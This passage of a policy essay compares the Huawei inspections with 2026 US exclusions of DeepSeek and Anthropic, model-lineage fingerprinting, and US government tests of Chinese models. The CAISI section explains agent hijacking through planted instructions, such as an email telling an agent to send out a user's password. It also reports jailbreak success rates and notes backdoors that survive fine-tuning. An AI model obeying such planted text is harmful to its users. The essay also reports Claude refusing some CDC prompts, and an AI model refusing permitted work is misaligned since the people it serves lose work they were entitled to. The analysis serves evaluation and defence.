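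The main objection is that an inspection covers only one version of a product, so a clean result does not extend to the supplier's next update. Huawei's updates often changed a large part of the product, and a two-year inspection cycle could not keep up with them. In principle, inspectors could examine and rebuild every update before operators installed it. HCSEC would have needed a much larger staff and a supplier whose builds routinely matched the inspected code, and it had neither. Even then, it might have missed a deliberate flaw that looked like an accident.

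The inspections succeeded in finding faults, and Britain learned things about Huawei that it could not have learned from the company's nationality. They could not show that Huawei would refuse an order from Beijing, because source code does not contain that information. The limits of January 2020 addressed that danger better, since keeping a supplier out of the core of the network restricts the damage it can do even if inspectors have missed something.

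### What carries over to AI models

Control over updates matters at least as much for AI. Telecoms operators received Huawei's software as files and could choose when to install a new version. Customers of a hosted AI model cannot choose when it is updated, so a government may have tested a version that is no longer running.

An agency that downloads an open-weight model does not have this problem, and it can match the tested version to the deployed one more easily than HCSEC could. It can compare hashes of the weights it tested and the weights on its servers. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, so if the hashes match, the weights are the same. Training the model further or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware changes the hash, and the agency then has to test the new version.

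But HCSEC also tried to trace the binary back to the code that produced it. For an AI model, that would mean retraining it and getting the same weights. Outsiders can rarely attempt this, because developers keep much of their training data private and training a large model is very expensive. Small differences in how the hardware does its calculations can also change the weights.

The biggest difference is that people can read source code but not a model's weights. The engineers in Banbury could count the unsafe functions, find the line that disguised one of them and tell Huawei which component to rewrite. By reading the code, they could also find a command that switched off security checks, even if they had never typed it. Someone looking for a backdoor in an AI model usually has to happen to try the input that triggers it.

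## DeepSeek and Anthropic: two exclusions from US government systems in 2026

Britain inspected Huawei's code for almost ten years before it removed the company from its 5G networks. In 2026, the US government moved faster against two AI developers, DeepSeek and the American company Anthropic, which develops Claude. It used the same law against both.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets officials bar a supplier from government purchasing if its products could expose federal systems to sabotage or spying. It grew out of a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) barred agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The Act created a Federal Acquisition Security Council, with members from several agencies, to review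 suspect suppliers. If the Council recommends an exclusion, DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence systems and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The Director issued the first such order in 2025, against the software company Acronis, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Separately, section 4713 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without going through the Council.

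### The DeepSeek order

After a review by the Council, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek. The Federal Register published the order on 20 October 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes its main terms. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems that hold compartmented intelligence.

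An agency that wants to keep a product must ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, in writing. The requesting agency must give a "compelling justification", such as a critical task it could not otherwise perform, and describe any other safeguards it would use.

The table sorts the reasons Mullin gave for the order by type of risk: the Chinese state's access to data, operational control of a deployed system, or behaviour in the weights.

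| Reason in the order | Kind of risk | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The company and its servers are in China, where the state can access private infrastructure | Data access, and potentially operational control | Location and Chinese law |
| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track users | Data access | How the hosted service works |
| Prompts may carry sensitive government data to China | Data access | Location of the servers |
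| DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Data access | Outside research on the app |
| The models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Partly behaviour in the weights | No cited test of a model |

Most of the argument depends on location, which is enough for the hosted service, as it was for the Czech warning. Some of Mullin's other concerns could apply to American models too, since they also collect personal data and work by prompt and response (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*), although a different government can demand the data.

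Mullin made less of operational control, and the harm he described was the loss of data.

Only the warning about malware concerns the models themselves, and the evidence for it is thin. The only research the order cites for it is a study of the iPhone app, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written article whose publisher's software searched all six pages of the order. An insecure app is a good reason to delete the app, but another company can run DeepSeek's weights without it. Malware is also a different problem from a hidden allegiance. A scanner can look for executable code hidden in a file of weights, but not for a planted disposition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has evaluated DeepSeek's models twice, but the order cites neither evaluation.

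### How far "DeepSeek implementations" reaches

The order does not define "implementations", and The Stochastic Parrot found that the word "weights" never appears in it. This matters because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a product can depend on one without any connection to the company.

Suppose an American contractor builds a help-desk tool for an agency. If the tool sends questions to DeepSeek's own service, the phrase clearly covers it, and Mullin's reasons apply because the questions end up in China. If the contractor downloads the weights and runs them in Virginia, the phrase still seems to cover the tool, but the data stays in the United States. The Czech government exempts this kind of use from its own ban. The contractor might instead use a model that another company trained further from DeepSeek's weights, or one trained on DeepSeek's answers. Or it might use a DeepSeek model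 only to write some of the tool's code, which fits "developed using" rather well.

Most of Mullin's reasons apply only to the first of these tools. If a DeepSeek model only wrote some of the code, the finished tool does not contain the model. The remaining danger is that the model inserted a flaw into the code, and a reviewer can look for flaws without knowing who or what wrote the code.

A broad reading would also be hard to obey. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, warns that tracking third-party uses of DeepSeek is a major problem, and a contractor may not know what its subcontractors used. A reading limited to DeepSeek's own service would be easier to apply and would address nearly all the stated dangers, but not behaviour planted in downloaded weights. Without a definition, each agency has to choose its own reading, and a cautious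 agency will probably remove more than the stated reasons justify.

### An exception window that had already closed

The order gave agencies 60 days from its issuance to request an exception. Johnson reported that the notice included a letter from Mullin dated 26 June, but Bot Mutiny and The Stochastic Parrot both give the original release date printed on the order as 24 July, so that date is better supported. Either way, the deadline passed before the Federal Register published the order. Counting from 26 June, it fell on 25 August. Counting from 24 July, it fell on 22 September, four weeks before publication.

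DHS may have sent the order to agencies in the summer, but a contractor who relied on the public notice would have learned of it too late to ask an agency to request an exception. The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days, so an agency could argue that they began on publication, which would move the deadline to 19 December.

SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reported that China objected on the day of publication. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology. Mao promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies. The remarks quoted in the press did not address Mullin's main point about Chinese law.

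### Other American measures

American lawmakers and officials have disagreed about whether to restrict DeepSeek by name or Chinese AI in general. In early 2025, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia led the response to DeepSeek in their states. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that would also keep other Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

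Proposals in Congress differed in the same way. A Senate bill summarised in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would screen by ownership, covering DeepSeek's application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company that High Flyer owns. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would screen by country. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would list AI from countries that the law treats as foreign adversaries, including China and Russia, and agencies would need an exemption to use anything on the list.

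In December 2025, Congress passed a law targeting DeepSeek's use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The DHS order then extended restrictions to civilian agencies. Some agencies, including the Department of Commerce, had already blocked DeepSeek on their own authority.

The General Services Administration also finished the contract clause whose first draft had required American AI. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the agency had adopted some public comments and could use the clause immediately, before formal rulemaking. The clause's title changed from one about safeguarding AI systems to one about safeguarding data within large language models. The clause took effect on 19 October, the day before the DeepSeek notice appeared.

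In an advisory on 8 September, three security agencies, including CISA, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models to train their own. The allegation concerns the conduct of those six companies specifically. Mullin could not have cited the advisory in July because it had not yet been published. It would support a charge of copying, which is different from building a model that secretly serves the Chinese state.

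None of these federal measures stops an ordinary American company from using a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined such use in a joint report on 20 November. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

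The committees' chairmen compared this with the spread of Huawei's equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. Their fears went well beyond hidden allegiance. They expected American companies to become dependent on models whose licences could become more expensive, and they were alarmed by how useful open-weight models are to hackers. They cited attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Any capable model that is freely available poses the same danger, including an American one. The committees also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and they grouped some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

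### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had passed a good deal of vetting before the Pentagon called it a risk. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also runs continuous vetting of cleared staff, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

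In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

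The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract must permit "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Amodei publicly agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but still refused to remove the two restrictions.

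Hegseth had given the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

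The Pentagon based its formal designations on section 4713 and on section 3252, an older law on military purchasing. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

### From remote access to trust

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. Much of it relied on the claim that Anthropic could still access Claude after the Pentagon had deployed it in a national security system. Such access would have been a form of operational control and a serious risk. In court the government backed away from the claim, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

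The government's remaining argument was that the department could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The concern is a real one, since a buyer who cannot read a model's weights depends partly on the developer's good faith, and a developer that objects to some of the buyer's work might train later versions to refuse it. The government cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record suggested malice.

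Anthropic answered that the government was retaliating against it for its views. The two restrictions were contract terms, and the company had no technical means to enforce them or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

The Pentagon knew about the restrictions, so they were not a hidden allegiance. Covert tampering with a model would be different, but Lin found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

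### Two courts, opposite results

The two laws led to two lawsuits. Lin heard the challenge to section 3252 and the wider bans. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, though the government won on a separation-of-powers claim and on some claims against individual agencies. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company's speech and had penalised it without first giving it due process. She thought officials' conduct contradicted their stated fears. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before the designation, and his department kept negotiating a contract with the company immediately after it. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

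Challenges under section 4713 go to the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic (2026) filed a petition on 9 March. On 8 April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the petition, though they expected the company to suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

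Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk covered by the law (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

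The majority's argument does not depend on Anthropic being disloyal, because a model that refuses a task during an operation creates a problem for the commander whether the developer is hostile or merely cautious. Henderson objects that Congress wrote the law to deal with other dangers, not with a supplier that openly states its limits.

The laws also define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 defines it as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 refers to "any person" and also covers other kinds of manipulation. An American company fits more easily under the second definition. That may partly explain why the rulings differed, but the judges also disagreed about whether the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

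Lin's decision remained in effect after the Washington ruling, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own purchases and out of contractors' work for it, but could not enforce the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth welcomed the Washington ruling as confirmation that the company was a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The government had appealed in April against Lin's preliminary order from March. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* calls the appeals court's reading of the law broad and suggests that other contractors may now be more careful about disputing publicly with the Pentagon.

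### Notice, evidence and nationality

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier excluded under the Act has 60 days after being notified to ask the Washington appeals court to review the decision. DeepSeek and Anthropic went through different procedures before that point.

When the Council recommends an exclusion, the supplier normally receives a notice and has 30 days to respond. The government's public entry for Acronis, reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, refers to such a notice. The Council also handled DeepSeek's case, but neither the Federal Register notice nor TechCrunch's report on it includes a statement from the company.

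Section 4713 also normally requires notice, but an agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon used this shortened procedure. Anthropic (2026) said in its court brief that the determination was dated 3 March but that the company received it only on 19 March, ten days after filing its petition. The judges who refused to suspend the designation in April acknowledged that deciding what is urgent enough to justify the shorter procedure was difficult, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon conceded in Lin's court that it had made procedural errors.

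DeepSeek thus seems to have gone through the more orderly process. But the government has had to defend its evidence against Anthropic in open court, where part of its case failed. Nobody has yet examined the sentence about malware in DeepSeek's models in the same way.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted that the supply-chain label usually goes to companies from countries the United States regards as adversaries. Anthropic's nationality did not protect it, because the Pentagon objected to its conduct and terms. The DHS order names no Chinese developer except DeepSeek, so Chinese origin alone was not enough to put a company on it. Officials have also worried about Moonshot and Alibaba, according to Johnson, and Mullin's argument about Chinese law applies to them as well. A civilian agency that deletes DeepSeek's app to comply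 with the order can still install Moonshot's, unless another rule forbids it.

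## NVIDIA models built on Chinese weights: what a country label leaves out

AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a small reasoning model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, may count as "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase the DeepSeek order does not define. Alibaba, a Chinese company, trained the original weights as part of its Qwen family. DeepSeek trained them further on answers from its own R1 model, and NVIDIA trained them again and released the result under its own name. An official who sorts models by developer would count this one as American.

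In August, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined AceReason-Nemotron-7B and other models in *Models don't have passports* to find out whether a model's ancestry remains detectable after another company has retrained and renamed it. The researchers work at Cisco, an American maker of network and security products, and at VAIL, a company that identifies models by how they behave.

### How one developer's model enters another's

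A developer can make a new model by downloading an existing one and training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The new model's weights start as an exact copy of the existing model's weights, called the base weights. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which its weights derive.

In distillation, the developer trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs and need not copy the teacher's weights. A developer can also have one model write questions, answers or whole conversations and train another on this synthetic data, or have one model score another's answers during training.

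A model can inherit from others in more than one way. NVIDIA built OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 5 million answers generated by DeepSeek's R1, according to the model's public documentation, *OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B*. Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as part of a model's lineage, but not training on synthetic data alone. That distinction is hard to apply here because the 5 million answers all came from one model.

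NVIDIA trained the weights of its largest Nemotron model itself, but Chinese models generated some of the training data. According to the company's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Qwen models generated some of the 20 trillion tokens of training text, including 5.4 million summaries of court cases. A DeepSeek model produced about 370,000 practice conversations in which it carried out command-line tasks. Other examples came from models made by OpenAI and the Chinese company MiniMax.

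The influence can also pass through a second company. EngGPT2's developers call it a "sovereign" model, but they trained it partly on an NVIDIA dataset that was partly generated with Qwen and DeepSeek models. *EngGPT2* (2026) states that anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset is bound by conditions in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the same dataset made up about 7 percent of its model's training mix.

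Chang and colleagues distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain. A country label directly captures only part of the first.

| Kind of information | What it covers | What a buyer learns from the publisher's country |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released and licensed the model | Where the last company in the chain is based |
| Weight provenance | The earlier models from which the weights derive | Nothing reliable |
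| Data provenance | Where the training data came from and how developers changed it | Nothing reliable |
| Influence of other models | Which models wrote training data or scored answers | Nothing reliable |
| Operational control | Who can host, update or switch off the deployed system | Something, if the publisher also runs the service |
| Behaviour | How the model responds in tests | At most a guess that needs testing |

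### Looking for Qwen in Nemotron

Nemotron suited the study because NVIDIA says where each model's base weights came from. Some came from Qwen, some from Meta's Llama models, and NVIDIA trained the rest itself. If base weights have a lasting effect on a model, the Qwen-based models should resemble Qwen most.

The researchers measured resemblance in two ways. Cisco's tool compares the weights, combining five measurements into one similarity score, and its catalogue held 184 models. VAIL's method compares behaviour rather than weights. It gives every model the same fixed input and summarises mathematically how the model turns that input into scores for the next token. VAIL's catalogue held 1,159 models.

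For each Nemotron model, the researchers took its nearest neighbours, meaning the models most similar to it, and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family. They used the nearest 15 in Cisco's catalogue and the nearest 100 in VAIL's, roughly 8 percent of each. They then calculated what they call enrichment:

enrichment = Qwen's share of the neighbours / Qwen's share of the whole catalogue

Qwen models made up 14.9 percent of VAIL's catalogue but an average of 28.1 percent of the neighbours of the Qwen-based Nemotron models. Dividing 28.1 by 14.9 gives an enrichment of 1.89, where a value of 1 would mean that Qwen models appeared among the neighbours no more often than by chance.

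| Source of the base weights | Behaviour: Qwen share of neighbours | Behaviour: enrichment | Weights: Qwen share of neighbours | Weights: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 1.89 | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| NVIDIA | 20.4% | 1.37 | 11.9% | 0.99 |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.26 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| All Nemotron models | 21.7% | 1.46 | 15.3% | 1.27 |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that NVIDIA's documentation predicts. To test whether this was luck, the researchers shuffled the results among the groups 100,000 times. Only one shuffle of the behavioural results produced an ordering as strong as the real one, and no shuffle of the weight results did. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had Qwen neighbours at exactly the chance rate in VAIL's catalogue, and Meta's had far fewer.

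The result for all Nemotron models together is weaker under the weight method. The 95 percent confidence interval around 1.27 runs from 0.99 to 1.56, so the data are just compatible with no enrichment. One would expect this from a group that mixes Qwen-based models with Llama-based ones that had no Qwen neighbours. The label "NVIDIA model" therefore describes ancestry poorly, even within one product family.

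The methods give different results for the models whose weights NVIDIA trained itself. Their weights resemble Qwen's no more than chance would predict, but their behaviour somewhat resembles Qwen's. Training on text that Qwen wrote could produce this pattern, because it would pass on Qwen's habits but not its weights. Chang and colleagues mention this explanation but cannot tell whether the pattern comes from such training or from differences between the two catalogues.

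### What a resemblance can prove

These group averages would be a bad way to judge a single model. Under the weight method, the Qwen share of neighbours ranged from 7 to 33 percent both among the Qwen-based models and among those with NVIDIA's own weights. Under the behavioural method, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours. The 27 Qwen-based models in VAIL's catalogue are also not 27 independent pieces of evidence, because 16 of them come from three product series.

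The researchers also knew the right answers from NVIDIA's documentation before they began. They showed that fingerprints match a known family tree, which is easier than discovering a hidden one. Unrelated models can resemble each other because they share a design or data, or have similar training goals.

No one in the study looked for a hidden allegiance or any other specific trait that Nemotron might have inherited. Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which backdoors that researchers had planted survived fine-tuning or passed from a teacher model to its student. Those experiments show that inheritance is possible, but they are not evidence that Qwen contains anything to inherit.

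Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains if buyers worry about lineage. That interest matters more for its advice that companies should investigate lineage than for its measurements, since Cisco publishes its fingerprinting tool as open-source software and NVIDIA's own documentation confirms the ancestry.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test for a single suspected parent and child, which compares the traces that training leaves in the two models' weights. On benchmarks that included versions of the older model GPT-2, every true descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. The score did not change when the researchers disguised a model's weights without altering what the model does. In a small trial on public models, the method correctly classified three models as relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven as unrelated.

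That test needs both sets of weights and, by design, treats a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, so it would miss DeepSeek's contribution to Nemotron 3 Ultra. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a method that compares outputs instead and works on models that share no weights, but it produces only hypotheses for further analysis.

### Cursor, Harvey and Kimi

NVIDIA publishes which models its own are built on, but not every company does. In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding tool company, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The connection became public only after Moonshot employees looked into the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A Cursor employee then said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest.

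Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains that the company chose it after testing candidates on coding knowledge and considering how efficiently they ran. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, still used Kimi K2.5.

In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, a hosting company, under a commercial agreement. So a Chinese company made the base weights, but Cursor trained and used them on another company's platform.

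Harvey, which makes AI for law firms, announced a similar model itself. It built Tenet, a research preview, by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Another Kimi model graded the work during training, because Harvey found it the best judge for the price. Moonshot's models therefore shaped Tenet through both its base weights and the grades used to train it.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes Chinese labs borrowing from American models. If the copying accusations against DeepSeek and others are right, some models with a Chinese label learned a good deal from American ones.

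### Passing the descendant and rejecting the copy

Suppose an agency bars Chinese models and enforces the rule by checking the publisher's name. It would accept OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B because NVIDIA published it, and reject Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B even if it ran on the agency's own servers. But NVIDIA's model began as a copy of Alibaba's. If Alibaba had planted something in those weights, NVIDIA's version might still contain it, and the agency would have accepted it without a closer look. Cisco warns of this problem in its summary of the research.

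Rejecting the Qwen copy is a mistake if the agency is worried about surveillance or interruption, since Alibaba has no control over a copy on the agency's servers. The same goes for Kimi K3. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because it was short of computing capacity, but still planned to release the weights so that others could host and modify the model themselves.

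The chairmen of two House committees consider the weights themselves dangerous. In April they wrote to Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, that American firms were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). If they are right, hosting the models locally would not remove the danger. They applied this view consistently by also investigating Cursor's maker over Composer 2, which a check of publishers' names would have passed. But showing that the weights serve the Chinese state requires evidence of how the models behave, beyond their ancestry.

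An agency could try to fix the blind spot by barring every model with Chinese ancestry, but that would exclude much of the Nemotron family. If the agency counted synthetic data as ancestry, it would also exclude Nemotron 3 Ultra and both of the "sovereign" models. The agency would learn little about any one model from such a common marker, much as the army learned little about any one Nisei from visits to Japan.

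### Bills of materials

Chang and colleagues suggest that developers publish a bill of materials for each model, like the component lists some software companies provide. It would list the base weights, the major datasets, the models that wrote training data or scored answers, the licences, and anyone who can still access or update the model after deployment. An agency could then apply a different rule to each kind of risk. If someone later found a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, the agency could look up which of its products derive from that model, which a list of suppliers would not show.

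These lists are weak evidence because developers would write them themselves. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts nearly three million model repositories, and that their stated parentage rests almost entirely on trust. In 2024 a company marketed Reflection-70B as a breakthrough until outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up. Fingerprints can catch some false entries, but a customer who rents a hosted model has no weights to compare. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, worse than missing a relationship. Security clearance rules have the opposite priority, since officials resolve doubts against the applicant.

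The publisher's country still determines which courts and regulators have power over the company and whom a customer can hold responsible. Fingerprinting a model can't establish either of these. A government may also want to favour domestic suppliers or impose sanctions on foreign ones, in which case the country is itself the criterion rather than a sign of something else. An agency that installs OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B can call an American company if something goes wrong with the model, though NVIDIA may know little more than the agency does about what Alibaba put into the weights.

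## US government tests of Chinese models: what origin predicts

An agency can test how a model behaves without knowing what its developer put into the weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese models since 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate them, and its duties include looking for security flaws and malign foreign influence. The results show roughly how well a model's country of origin predicts its behaviour.

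### What CAISI measures

CAISI tests for political narratives by asking a model questions, in more than one language, about subjects that are sensitive in China. It compares the answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. The score is the average percentage of those talking points that the answers match.

Agent hijacking is a security weakness. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, so it reads a lot of text that its user did not write. CAISI explains that an attacker can insert malicious instructions into that text. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their email, and one message might contain an instruction to send the user's password to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it without changing the model's weights.

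### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, gave CAISI's first results on a Chinese developer. It compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

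DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the US models, though the rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 model agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for US models.

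The US government had an interest in these results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quoted a congressman who hoped they would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In September 2025 it found that a US model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model at similar performance, but when CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, the Chinese model was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks.

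In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, matched about 26 percent of the CCP's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as R1-0528's, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since September, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek.

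CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported the next hijacking results in July. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, is on the Entity List, an American trade blacklist that also includes Huawei, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, as a cautious agency might. It planted 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, with four malicious goals. For each combination, the real test used the attack that had worked best in a trial round. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

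CAISI then used software that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious goal and one way of planting the text. CAISI also tested the American models with the safeguards their developers add around them, while GLM-5.2 had none, so part of the remaining gap may come from those safeguards rather than the models' weights.

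| Published | Model | Political narratives | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Four times as many misleading narratives as US models | R1-0528 12 times as likely as US frontier models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English | No result reported |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | No result reported | No result reported |
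| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No result reported | Never hijacked by public attacks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | No result reported | No result reported |

CAISI has shifted its attention towards what Chinese models can do for hackers. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the model's skill at attacking computer systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for such attacks. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their own tests. These evaluations are useful to anyone defending a network, but they do not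 measure whose interests a model favours.

### Why origin predicts censorship better than security

Country of origin predicts censorship because Chinese law sets the same content rules for every company that offers a generative AI service in China. These services must "adhere to core socialist values" and may not produce content that could undermine national unity. A buyer who knows only that a model is Chinese can therefore reasonably expect it to avoid or slant some political subjects.

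Resistance to hijacking depends largely on how much work a developer puts into it, which can change from one release to the next, and no law requires Chinese developers to make models that are easy to hijack. An agency that concluded from the DeepSeek results in 2025 that Chinese models were insecure would have been wrong about GLM-5.2 less than a year later, at least for known attacks. However, CAISI has published hijacking results for only a few Chinese models, and the closed American models still appeared to hold out longer than GLM-5.2 against attacks devised for each model.

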